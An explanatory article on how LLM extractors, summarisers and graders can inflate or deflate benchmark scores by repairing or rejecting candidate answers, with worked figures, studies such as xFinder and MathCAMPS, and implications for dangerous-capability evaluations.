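# Using a stronger language model to summarise or grade a weaker model's answers, and how to keep it from inflating the score

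## Why evaluations pass one model's answers through another model

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is normally the share it answers correctly. Current models mostly reply in free text, from one sentence to several pages of reasoning, with the answer somewhere inside. Scoring a reply therefore requires finding the answer in the text and comparing it with the known one. Many evaluations use a second language model for this step, often a more capable one than the model being tested.

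The second model can answer some of the questions itself, so it may record a right answer where the first model gave a wrong one or none (a repair). It may also reject a right answer from the first model (a loss). In both cases, the score no longer accurately describes the first model.

### From a question to a score

ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, includes one about the average speed of a runner who covers 100 metres. The correct option is B, 5 metres per second. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) gave the question to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and its response ended, "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s."

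In this example, Qwen2.5-7B is the candidate model, which is the model whose ability the benchmark measures. An extractor converts its response into a final answer that a program can compare, here the letter B. The program then checks that letter against the reference answer, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. The extractor can be a simple text-matching rule or a language model.

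Two letters are easy to compare, but formulas, names and whole sentences are harder, so many evaluations use a grader for them. A grader, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that returns a verdict or a mark. It often extracts the answer in the same pass. Very long responses may first go to a summariser, a model that shortens or rewrites them for the extractor or grader. "Evaluator model" means any model that processes a response before it is scored.

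An evaluation can avoid grading free text by asking multiple-choice questions and reading the probability that the candidate model assigns to each answer letter. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tried this on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters scored 77.2% when it wrote out its answers. It scored 21.1% when Verma read the letter probabilities at the first position after a chat template (the fixed text around each turn of a conversation), where the answer letter did not reliably belong. Guessing among four options would score about 25%. A different probability set-up gave 75.8%, so the method can work, but it requires answer options and doesn't let the candidate reason first.

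### Where text-matching rules go wrong

A text-matching rule takes little compute, gives the same result every time and contains no knowledge of the subject, but it can miss a correct answer written in a format it doesn't cover. Lyu put the runner question to a second model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This model also chose B, but wrote the letter inside a LaTeX box, the frame that marks a final result in typeset mathematics. A rule that reads only boxes would mark only the second model's answer correct. Under that rule, the extra training appears to raise accuracy by 30.6 points on 500 ARC-Challenge questions, while an extractor that also reads answers in plain sentences finds a gain of 9.8 points in the same responses. Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four such pairs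 of models, Lyu attributes 82% of the apparent gain to format. That share varies greatly between models, and was close to zero for a larger pair with 32 billion parameters.

Verma isolated the effect of the extractor, the rule that picks the final answer out of a response, by scoring the same set of responses with three different rules. Qwen3-8B had generated the responses to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems. A rule that takes the last number in the response gave 90.37%. A rule that takes the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%, because some responses put their final value elsewhere. A looser rule, which looks for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic. The spread of 35.78 points comes entirely from the rules. The test does not establish which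 score is closest to the model's true accuracy.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two published rules for extracting a CVSS vector, a coded string that rates the severity of a software vulnerability, from a model's response. One rule searches only the final answer line, while the other takes the last vector anywhere in the response. When at least one rule found a vector, the two gave different results 30.4% of the time, and 96.5% of the time for one model, Primus-Merged.

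Even after a rule has located the answer, it can fail to match it to the reference answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), Gemma 3 models followed the requested format and still lost marks, often because their wordy answers did not match the reference text. That paper used another language model's verdicts as the standard for correctness, so the lost marks are relative to that grader. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, used human judgments instead. LLM graders' verdicts had correlations above 96% with the human ones, and text patterns did far worse. On MMLU, the text patterns ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B, while the human readers and the LLM grader both ranked it below. A high correlation does not show whether the grader's remaining errors raise or lower scores.

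Pattern-matching rules are still adequate for much multiple-choice grading. *ABCD* (2026) found that for most models the main patterns could extract an answer from about 98% of responses to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. When these fail, MMLU-Pro's own code falls back on the last standalone capital letter from A to J, which can be the pronoun "I". The *ABCD* procedure picks an option at random when a response contains no answer, so an empty response to a ten-option question still has a one in ten chance of being marked correct.

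### What a language model adds

A language model can read an answer in almost any form, so evaluators don't have to write new text patterns for the way each model formats its answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes a modest version of this approach. The evaluation first applies a series of text patterns to each multiple-choice response, then sends the response and the question to OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini. The prompt lists the valid letters and asks for the one given in the response. GPT-4o mini can write at most four tokens (word fragments), too few to reason in writing. If it returns a letter, that letter overrides the pattern's result.

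The usual reason for using a capable evaluator model is that short answers to hard questions can be difficult to grade. The evaluator may have to recognise that two formulas are equal, or that two names refer to the same compound, and a weak model will often get this wrong.

The same capability is a problem when the candidate has not finished its answer. In another of Verma's runs, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59.2% of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses, and accuracy was 51.55%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 93.18%. A response that is cut off usually causes a parsing failure, where the extractor finds no final answer and the evaluation marks the response wrong. A capable model given the question and the unfinished working could complete the calculation itself.

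### The grader of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presents 2,500 expert-written questions from dozens of subjects and includes the grader's full instructions. Multiple-choice questions make up 24% of the set, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam; the others ask for a short answer. The candidate model must give an explanation, an answer, and its confidence in that answer as a percentage, each labelled separately.

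The grader is o3-mini-2025-01-31, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. It receives the question, the whole response and the reference answer. Structured decoding, a setting that forces the output into a fixed form, holds it to four fields:

- the exact final answer in the response, or "None" if there is no such answer to extract;
- an explanation of why that answer does or does not agree with the reference answer;
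- a verdict, which is "yes" for a match or for a number within a small margin of error, and "no" for anything inconsistent, ambiguous or not equivalent;
- the candidate's confidence, with 100 as the default if the response gives none.

The instructions for the second field prohibit the grader from discussing the problem's background or arguing for any answer other than the reference answer, and tell it to "focus only on whether the answers match". They also include "do not attempt to solve the problem". Experiments are needed to show whether graders obey such an instruction.

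A worked example shows how much the comparison can involve. With θ standing for π/n, the reference answer is cos θ / (2(1 + cos θ)) and the candidate's answer is cot θ / (2 cot(θ/2)). Since cot θ equals cos θ / sin θ and cot(θ/2) equals (1 + cos θ) / sin θ, sin θ cancels and the two answers are the same. The correct verdict is "yes", which comparing the strings would never produce. The grader has to do some mathematics to reach that verdict, even though its prompt forbids it to solve the problem.

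A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so the grader has already read the reference answer when it extracts the candidate's answer. Putting the extraction field first can mislead readers into thinking that the grader extracts the answer before it looks at the reference.

Phan and colleagues had found the opposite error, right answers marked wrong, while they were collecting questions. They accepted only questions that current models failed, with GPT-4o as the automatic judge, and they instructed human reviewers to double-check the failures because the judge sometimes missed right answers. Experts also dispute some of the reference answers, and an audit put the rate of disagreement at 15.4% for the public questions. When a reference answer is wrong, a grader that isn't allowed to argue for a different answer will mark a correct response wrong.

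Other groups grade the same exam with other prompts. Code from Hazy Research, a group at Stanford University, fills a template with the question, the target answer and the predicted answer, and gives credit only for the verdict "CORRECT".

### What an evaluator model may see

Evaluation designers vary widely in what they include in the evaluator model's prompt, even for similar tasks. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, gave its extractor only the candidate's solution, with instructions to take the expression in the LaTeX box or, if there was none, the final conclusion. Lyu checked his own rule-based extractor against LLM readers that were given the question, the options and one response, but not the reference answer, the candidate's name or any other extractor's reading. Based on the LLM readings, format accounted for 77% of the apparent gain, close to the 82% found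 with his extractor.

| Evaluator model | Question | Options | Reference answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader of Phan and colleagues | yes | if the question text includes them | yes | whole |
| Extractor in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* | yes | valid letters | no | whole |
| Readers of Lyu | yes | yes | no | whole |
| Extractor in *HLE-Verified* | no | no | no | whole |

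Each input has a use. If the response to the runner question had ended with "5 m/s" and no letter, an extractor would have needed the answer options to match it to B. The reference answer lets a grader check the response without expertise in the subject. The question helps the grader interpret a terse reply, and the grader would also need it to work out an answer itself.

An evaluator model may receive the candidate's full reasoning or only the final line. Sending only the final line leaves fewer intermediate results to mistake for an answer, but it drops any answer the candidate wrote earlier, as the two CVSS rules showed for Primus-Merged.

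### How strong the grader is

In early 2025 o3-mini was a strong choice of grader. At its high-effort setting it answered 13.4% of the exam's text-only questions correctly, the best result of the eight models Phan and colleagues tested on them. As of November 2026 Scale Labs still names the same version as its extractor and judge, although the top score on the leaderboard has reached 54.80%. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that runs the exam itself, reports 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page. The grader was stronger than the models it graded in early 2025, but this is no longer true for many current candidates.

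A grader that is weaker than the candidate is less of a problem when it has the reference answer, because it doesn't need to solve the question itself. o3-mini is probably good enough to grade answers that are a letter or a whole number. The risk is with formulas, because a stronger candidate may write a correct one in an unusual form that the grader cannot recognise as equivalent to the reference.

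OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* also set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the documented grader, o3-mini-2025-01-31. After a shutdown, according to OpenAI, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini are due to follow on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna in place of all three. Scale Labs cautions that a different judge model or prompt can change how edge cases are graded, such as how precise an answer must be. Two candidates that answer the same 2,500 questions a few months apart can therefore have graders of quite different ability.

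## What it means for the evaluator model to inflate a score

Changing the grader can raise or lower a score, so measuring the score's error requires a standard that doesn't depend on any grader. That standard is the stated answer, which is what a careful human reader would record as the candidate's answer. Some responses have no stated answer. The grader makes a repair when it gives credit for a response whose stated answer is wrong or missing, and a loss when it withholds credit even though the stated answer is right.

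An answer is "right" here if it agrees with the reference answer. A mistake in the reference answer also distorts the score, but it would do so even if a perfect human reader graded the answers, so it counts as neither a repair nor a loss.

### How the two errors change the score

Let p be the share of responses whose stated answer is right. The loss rate m is the share of these that the evaluation marks wrong, and the repair rate r is the share of the other responses that it marks right. Because r applies only to responses without a right stated answer, a repair rate of 10% affects more responses from a poor model than from a good one.

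Suppose the candidate answers N questions. It gives pN right stated answers, and the evaluation credits pN(1 − m) of them. The other (1 − p)N responses deserve no credit, but (1 − p)Nr get it anyway. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the observed score S:

S = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting p leaves the bias:

S − p = (1 − p)r − pm

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation using terms from medical testing, where the judge's sensitivity is 1 − m and its specificity is 1 − r. The table applies the formula to a repair rate of 10% and a loss rate of 2%.

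| True share right (p) | Right answers credited | Undeserved credit | Observed score (S) | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | +10.0 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 8.0% | 27.6% | +7.6 |
| 50% | 49.0% | 5.0% | 54.0% | +4.0 |
| 80% | 78.4% | 2.0% | 80.4% | +0.4 |
| 95% | 93.1% | 0.5% | 93.6% | −1.4 |

Weak models gain most because they give the evaluator more wrong answers to repair. The model with 20% accuracy gives 80 wrong answers in every 100, and eight of them earn credit. The model with 80% accuracy gives only 20, so it gains two points from repairs but loses 1.6 of those points because the evaluator marks some right answers wrong.

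The bias changes sign at p = r/(r + m), which is 83.3% in this example. At that point the observed score equals the true score, although 3.3% of the verdicts are wrong, half in each direction. An accurate total is therefore only weak evidence that the grader is accurate. Lee and colleagues illustrate the same crossover with a much worse grader, at r = 0.30 and m = 0.10, which overestimates every model whose true score is below 75% and underestimates every model whose true score is above it.

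For two models A and B with the same error rates, the formula also gives the gap between them:

S(A) − S(B) = (p(A) − p(B))(1 − m − r)

The factor here is 0.88, so the true gap of 60 points between the models at 20% and 80% shrinks to 52.8 points. The models stay in the same order as long as m and r add up to less than 1, which could be enough for someone who only wants a ranking.

Much depends on the equal-rates assumption, though. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a paper on deciding from automated tests whether to release a new version of a system, gives an example where it fails. The judge has a repair rate of 5% for both versions, but a loss rate of 10% for the old version and 13% for the new one. The new version is truly better, with an accuracy of 65% against 63%, but the judge scores it 0.25 points lower. Adding more test questions would make the wrong conclusion look more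 certain.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences on MMLU-Pro by measuring the factor 1 − m − r separately for two candidates. With Mistral Large as the judge of biology questions, the factor was 0.382 for responses from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.094 for responses from Gemma 3 12B, on which the judge may have been no better than chance. On the mathematics questions, where the same judge did better, the candidates' true accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but the judge's raw verdicts put the less accurate candidate 4.6 points ahead.

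The candidate's strength probably also affects r, in two opposing ways. A strong candidate's failures tend to fall on hard questions, which the evaluator may not be able to answer either. But a strong candidate that runs out of space has often done most of the work, leaving the evaluator an easy last step. Which effect is larger will depend on the benchmark, so it is risky to apply a repair rate measured on one candidate to another.

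The rate r includes undeserved credit from any cause, including lucky guesses from the random fallback in the *ABCD* procedure. An evaluator model can score far above chance by solving the question itself, as some extractors do.

### Recovery of a badly formatted answer

An evaluator model can find a right answer that a text-matching rule misses without repairing the response. In the runner question, an evaluator that matches a bare "5 m/s" to option B has recovered a right answer that the candidate stated. But if the response ends after noting that the runner took 20 seconds to cover 100 metres, and the evaluator records B, it has repaired the response by doing the division itself. This counts as a repair even though the division is trivial and the candidate could very probably have done it.

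Recovery matters because a model can solve a problem but fail to follow the required format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), a study of structured output, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on a set of hard mathematics problems when they could reason freely, but diverged sharply under format constraints. An evaluation that didn't recover answers would make two models with nearly equal mathematical ability look very different. Recovery lowers m and doesn't change r. An evaluator model that gives a higher score than a text-matching rule may be recovering answers, inflating the score, or both, and the higher score alone isn't enough to tell which.

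The evaluator may do work to compare two answers, but not to produce one. For example, the grader of Humanity's Last Exam had to do some trigonometry to see that two expressions were equal, and both were finished answers. A rule that let the evaluator read but not calculate would be too strict, because it would forbid this kind of comparison.

### Hard cases

The definition depends on what a careful human reader would record, so it is useful only if careful readers agree. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four people read 1,000 multiple-choice responses from eight small models and record the intended option, or "no valid answer" with a reason. On the 200 responses that all four read, their agreement was 98.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and 97.0 when the models reasoned step by step. In the cases that remain difficult, readers need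 a convention that is set before scoring starts.

A response's reasoning can support one option while its final answer names another. One response in that study correctly explains that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then concludes, "Answer: B. Africa". A reader who takes the last explicit answer would record Africa, while the study's annotators treated such conflicts as no valid answer. The response gets no credit under either rule, so an evaluator that records Europe has repaired the answer, even if that reading seems sensible.

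When the reasoning is wrong but the final letter is right, taking the last answer gives credit and the annotators' convention gives none. The conventions also differ on a response such as "Answer: C. bank" when "bank" is option B, which the annotators also treated as invalid. Designers who choose one convention and check their grader against human labels made under the other will count disagreements about the rule as grader errors.

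If a response is cut off before it commits to an answer, an evaluator that gives it credit is supplying the answer itself. If the response had already reached "5 m/s" and was cut off during a final check, a reader could reasonably record 5 m/s as its answer. The rule for scoring cut-off responses matters most when there are many of them. In *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark on the analysis of arguments, Qwen3-32b used up its token budget without a final output in 5,845 of 7,720 attempts (76%) at one group of tasks. On a benchmark with that share of unfinished responses, an evaluator that supplied correct answers for 10% of them would raise the score by about 7.6 points.

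**Unevaluated formulas.** Suppose the response to the runner question ends with "100/20 metres per second". A grader that checks only for equality will accept it, because the quantity is correct. The same grader would accept "17 × 24" as the answer to "What is 17 × 24?", although that response only repeats the question. Whether a formula is a finished answer therefore also depends on what the question asks for. If it asks for an expression, any equivalent expression is a finished answer, as in the trigonometry example. If it asks for a number, evaluating the formula is part of the task, and an evaluator that does this is repairing the response. "100/20" falls somewhere between these cases, and a benchmark could defensibly accept or reject it, provided that it treats all candidates alike.

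Another response in the study by Molfese and colleagues goes through four statements about a cubic function and calls each one the correct answer. The first is correct, but the response doesn't choose it over the others, so an evaluator that records it as the answer has made that choice itself.

School examiners face the same problem, and their rules differ. AQA's *AS and A-level Chemistry* guidance applies the principle "right + wrong = wrong" to extra answers in a list, so each error cancels a correct response. Under Pearson's *GCE maths general marking guidance*, examiners instead mark the response that the student indicates or, if several attempts remain, the most complete one. The harshest rule comes from a different Pearson qualification. Under Pearson Edexcel's *Edexcel Functional Skills Maths Level 2 Past Paper 4 MS* (2023), a student who shows several methods and no definitive answer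 gets the marks of the lowest-scoring method. The response about the cubic function would fail under the AQA and Functional Skills rules. Under the GCE rule, the result would depend on which of the four attempts an examiner found most complete.

A later statement can also withdraw an earlier one. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests for base models (models not trained to follow instructions), describes a model that wrote "C" and then explained why C was wrong. This can happen because a base model continues a text plausibly, and a plausible text may include a wrong answer for teaching purposes. An extractor that keeps only the "C" records an answer that the rest of the text contradicts.

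### The answer given or the ability shown

A disagreement about what a benchmark should credit underlies several of these cases. The response about the figurines contains the right fact, and the candidate seems to have learned it. On one view, the benchmark is meant to measure that knowledge, so the real error is giving the response a zero.

Measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies whether scores mean what researchers take them to mean, helps to locate the disagreement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains that a measurement is valid when its scores reflect the concept researchers have defined. Random error makes results inconsistent from run to run, while systematic error pushes them in one direction and undermines validity. Repair is systematic error if the concept is "answers the question correctly", but the same verdict might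 be accurate if the concept is "has the knowledge and skill to answer".

The best case for crediting ability comes from psychology. Young children often fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability it targets, such as misunderstanding the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in language models. In one of their puzzles, the model has to find the price of a coat that is $10 cheaper than a chair, given that the two items come to $13 in total. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The model had to write the answer in the demanding version, while in the less demanding one the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to $1.50 and $3.

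Across analogies, puzzles, word prediction and judgments of grammar, models scored lower on the more demanding versions of the tasks, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. If that holds for benchmarks generally, strict scoring understates the ability of weak models in particular and exaggerates the gap between them and strong ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on one occasion. A single success or failure doesn't prove whether a model has the capacity.

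One argument for crediting only the stated answer is that users get the response, not the ability behind it. If an assistant's reasoning leads to Europe but it tells the user Africa, it has given bad information. The stronger argument in grading is that a response that stops one step short doesn't show whether the candidate could have taken that step, which is what the benchmark exists to test. An evaluator model that takes the step itself substitutes its own ability for the missing evidence. The score then depends on which evaluator the designers chose, and it can rise when they upgrade the evaluator even if the candidate hasn't changed.

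Hu and Frank's work is compatible with this reply. In the less demanding versions of their tests, they read the candidate's own probabilities, so all the evidence still came from the candidate. Their results support changes to the test, such as longer token limits and more forgiving formats, but give much less support to letting a second model finish the answer.

Human examiners can also score the method and the answer separately. AQA's *Mark Scheme* (2024) for GCSE mathematics has method marks for a correct approach, accuracy marks for the results that follow from it, and follow-through marks for correct working after an earlier slip. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) similarly gave language models one score for the final selection and another for the reasoning. The reasoning score required every step to be correct, and because the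 researchers could not automate that judgment, three trained students did most of the marking by hand. This takes considerable work, but readers can see from the two scores whether a model reasons well but answers badly.

For a leaderboard or a choice between products, it is better to score the stated answer, because it is closest to what a user will receive. If a program will use the output, even extracting an answer from the wrong format may be too generous, since that format will break the program. A reasoning score is more useful for research into what a model has learned, and should be reported alongside the answer score but separately from it.

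### Tests for dangerous abilities

Scoring errors have different consequences when a test measures whether a model could help with, say, a biological weapon. An understated score may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards, which is usually more harmful than the needless restrictions and delay that an overstated score may cause. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that elicitation, which means drawing out the most that a model can do, exists largely to prevent understatement. The safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits its signatories to minimise "under-elicitation" and to give evaluation teams the means to fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower their estimates.

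There is a good argument for crediting a response that stops just short, since a person with some training could do the last step. But that person's help is then part of what the test measures, so the helper should have a realistic level of skill. The code asks evaluators to match the elicitation capabilities of the relevant misuse actors. A frontier model acting as grader may know far more than those actors do, so a generous grader isn't necessarily the safe choice.

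Inflation also undermines the common practice of reading such test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends this reading, with a safety margin added, because better prompting might reveal more capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise finds that current tests can't generally rule out a harmful capability. A score that includes the evaluator's repairs is no longer a lower bound, because part of it reflects the evaluator's ability.

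Repairs can create false reassurance when two models are compared. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, one condition for treating a new model as "similarly safe" to a reference model is that its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher, within a negligible margin of error. If the reference model's true score is 20% and the new model's is 30%, the error rates in the earlier example give observed scores of 27.6% and 36.4%, so a true increase of 10 points appears as 8.8. If the grader repairs the reference model's responses more often than the new model's, the increase shrinks further and could vanish. The code tells signatories to allow a wide safety margin for measurement error, but the width should depend on r and m, so someone has to measure both.

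A better way to avoid understating the candidate's score is to rerun its unfinished responses with a higher token limit, or to ask it for a final answer. Any additional credit then reflects what the candidate did.

### Other sources of inflated scores

Repair is easy to confuse with three other problems that make a model look better than it is. They need different remedies.

If the test questions and their answers were in the candidate's training data, the candidate may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Even a perfect human reader would credit that answer, because it is right. In the formula, p is high, while r and m can both be zero. Using new questions solves this problem, but changing the grader does not. However, the evaluator may also have seen the benchmark in training, in which case it can supply right answers from memory and raise r.

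Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour text it wrote itself. It doesn't require the grader to know the right answer, and it is mainly a concern when graders judge quality or choose between two responses. In right-or-wrong grading, it would make the grader's error rates vary with the author of the response. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* names it as one cause of the unequal error rates that can reverse a comparison.

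Preference leakage is a less direct bias, in which a grader favours models trained on its own output or on that of a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Preference Leakage*, and they count two models as related if one descends from the other through further training or if both belong to the same family. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller student models on each set. The three large models then judged the students against one another. For each pair of judges, the researchers averaged the two judges' win rates for a student, then calculated the percentage by which the rate from the judge that had supplied the student's training data exceeded that average.

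With GPT-4o and Gemini as the pair, the excess was 23.6% for students built on Mistral-7B and 27.9% for students built on Qwen-2.5-14B. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. In a further comparison of model sizes, the smallest students benefited most. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn surface features that recur in the training text, such as its format, and that the related judge then gives higher scores to answers that have them. Repair also raises weak models' scores more, but this is because they leave more wrong answers to correct.

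The usual remedy is to choose graders unrelated to the candidate. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models without labelled data, drops any judge from the same vendor as the model under test. But *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) points out that models from different developers, such as Yi-1.5 and LLaMA-3, probably share training data, which makes independence hard to guarantee. Independence also doesn't prevent repair, because a grader from an unrelated developer can divide 100 by 20 as well as one from the candidate's own family.

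## How a summary or an extracted answer can supply what the response lacked

An evaluator model can repair a response at any stage where it writes text of its own. A summariser has more room to add something than an extractor, because it rewrites the whole response, while an extractor writes only a letter, a number or a short phrase. Either kind of repair happens before the grader compares the result with the reference answer, so even a grader that makes no mistakes will credit it.

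### Extractors that see the question

Molfese and colleagues write extraction as a function. A text-matching rule computes the answer as s(t), using only the candidate's response t. A language-model extractor computes s(t, q, C), where q is the question and C is the set of answer options. The question and options help the extractor with matching, but they are also enough for it to answer the question without t. If a response doesn't contain the right answer, a text-matching rule can credit it only by accident, for example by picking up a stray letter.

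They tested two versions of xFinder, a language model that another group had fine-tuned solely to extract answers: xFinder-Llama, with 8 billion parameters, and xFinder-Qwen, with 500 million. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, MMLU-Redux (a subset of MMLU checked and corrected by experts) and OpenBookQA, whose science questions each combine a fact with some common sense. The candidate models received the questions in four ways: with no instruction about format, with an instruction to reason step by step, with a required answer format, and after five worked examples.

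The researchers then compared each method's readings with human annotations of 1,000 responses. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance) multiplied by 100.

| Prompt to the candidate | Text patterns | xFinder-Llama | xFinder-Qwen | Between humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format instruction | 90.7 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 98.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84.3 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 97.0 |
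| Required answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |
| Average | 92.5 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 98.5 |

The choice of extractor hardly mattered when the candidate followed a fixed format, but it mattered more when the candidate reasoned before answering, as most current models do. On those responses, xFinder did better than the text patterns but still fell well short of the human level. If the four options are about equally common, a kappa of 90 means disagreeing on roughly 7.5% of responses, and the human figure of 97 means disagreeing on a little over 2%.

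The larger xFinder model has 16 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its extracted answers matched those of the human readers no more often. Extracting an answer seems to require little general ability, at least for multiple-choice questions, so using a much stronger extractor for such a benchmark increases the risk that it will repair the answer and may add little accuracy.

Kappa counts a disagreement the same whether it raises or lowers the candidate's score. Finding out which way the disagreements push the score requires looking at what the extractors do with responses that contain no right answer.

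### Responses that human readers leave blank

The human annotators found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 responses, but xFinder often assigned one to these anyway. Molfese and colleagues examined this tendency with an adversarial set of difficult responses that should be read as having no valid answer. In some, the reasoning supports one option and the conclusion names another, as in the response about Venus figurines. Others endorse several options, like the one about the cubic function.

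xFinder-Llama flagged 1.9% of the self-contradicting responses as having no valid answer, and 10.9% of those with multiple answers. It therefore recorded a definite option for about 98% of the first group and 89% of the second.

These figures measure how rarely the extractor abstains, not how often it inflates the score. If the extractor records either Africa or Europe for the response about the figurines, it has failed to abstain, but only Europe, the right option, gives the candidate undeserved credit. When a response endorses all four options, the candidate gets credit if the extractor happens to record the right one.

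### Whether the extractor solves the question

A direct test has to remove the candidate's answer. Molfese and colleagues made up responses that list every option but choose none, and gave them to the extractors with the real questions. A sound extractor would report no valid answer every time.

For each version of the test, they recorded the share of these responses to which the extractor assigned an option. They also recorded what they call relative accuracy, which is how often the assigned option was the reference answer. On MMLU-Redux with the prompt A version, xFinder-Llama assigned an option to 58.9% of the responses, and its relative accuracy was 68.2%.

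The two numbers have to be multiplied, because relative accuracy is a share of the labelled responses only. Another result in the same test confirms this reading. On OpenBookQA with prompt C, xFinder-Llama labelled 5.8% of the responses and had a relative accuracy of 89.9%, which would be impossible if the second figure were a share of all responses. For MMLU-Redux the calculation is:

0.589 × 0.682 = 0.402

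Out of 1,000 responses that contain no answer, xFinder-Llama would assign an answer to 589, and about 402 of those would be marked correct. If it had picked among the four options at random, only about 147 of the 589 would have been correct, so guessing can't account for most of the undeserved credit. The extractor was using the question, either to work out the answer or to reproduce one memorised in training.

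For OpenBookQA with prompt C, the same multiplication gives 5.2%. The extractor was more accurate there, but it abstained far more often. The repair rate on answerless responses depends on both how often the extractor records an answer and how often that answer is right. A stronger model will usually be right more often. Once it is right nearly every time, the repair rate is close to the rate at which it fails to abstain.

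A forced-choice prompt tells the extractor to pick one of the options even if none fits, so the extractor cannot abstain. The repair rate on answerless responses then equals the extractor's own accuracy on those questions, which could be above 90% for a strong model on an old benchmark.

The 40% figure comes from artificial text, so it doesn't measure how often the extractor repairs real responses. A real response without an answer usually contains some reasoning, which may lead the extractor towards the right option or may contain the mistake that stopped the candidate from finishing. As a rough guide, if xFinder-Llama repaired 40% of the 58 answerless responses in the annotated sample, it would wrongly credit about 23 of them and raise the score by 2.3 points. The effect would be much larger on a benchmark where many responses reach the length limit before giving an answer.

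None of this required an extractor stronger than the candidate. xFinder-Llama has 8 billion parameters, which makes it about the size of the larger candidates in the study. An extractor with the same overall ability as the candidate can still supply right answers if it has different knowledge or gives an answer where the candidate doesn't.

### Re-reading only the failures

To save money, many evaluations score every response with a rule, then use a language model to regrade only the responses that the rule marked wrong. This one-way regrading can only change marks from wrong to right.

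*MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) tested models on school mathematics problems generated from the United States' Common Core curriculum. A rule first extracted the numerical answer from each response. If the response was marked incorrect, Llama-3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted the answer again, using a prompt with handwritten examples of solutions and their final answers. If the new number was correct, the candidate got credit and went on to any follow-up questions about the same problem.

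They acknowledge that this step can only raise accuracy, and found that it mattered for a few models, especially DeepSeek's, which often answered in a format the rule didn't expect. Across all 23 candidates, they noticed only a handful of cases where either method extracted the right answer from a wrong response. In one example, the correct answer is 2 and the response reads "On day 2, Sally bought 9 dolls". The rule extracts the 2, although the response's answer is 9.

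That is reassuring evidence, though it is a count of cases they noticed, not a measured rate. The design helps to explain the result, since the answers are numbers, the problems are at school level, and the extractor had to read a solution, not judge it. The risk of inflation is greater for weaker candidates, however. Gemma 2B scored 51% and GPT-4o 92%, so Llama-3 70B re-read at least 49% of Gemma's responses but only somewhat more than 8% of GPT-4o's. If it tended to repair answers, it would have had about six times as many opportunities to do so for the weaker model.

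*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents to anticipate their own mistakes, still uses this practice on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. These benchmarks ask questions that require facts from more than one source. An exact match with any accepted answer counts as correct. If there is no match but the response contains an extracted answer, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna is used for a second check. It receives the question, the accepted answers, the full response and the extracted answer.

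This version has a safeguard that the older one lacks. The evaluation extracts an answer before calling the judge, and a response without one never reaches the judge. The prompt also instructs the judge to mark a blank, missing or placeholder answer incorrect. The judge therefore has little opportunity to finish an incomplete response. It also receives the accepted answers, so grading requires no knowledge of the subject.

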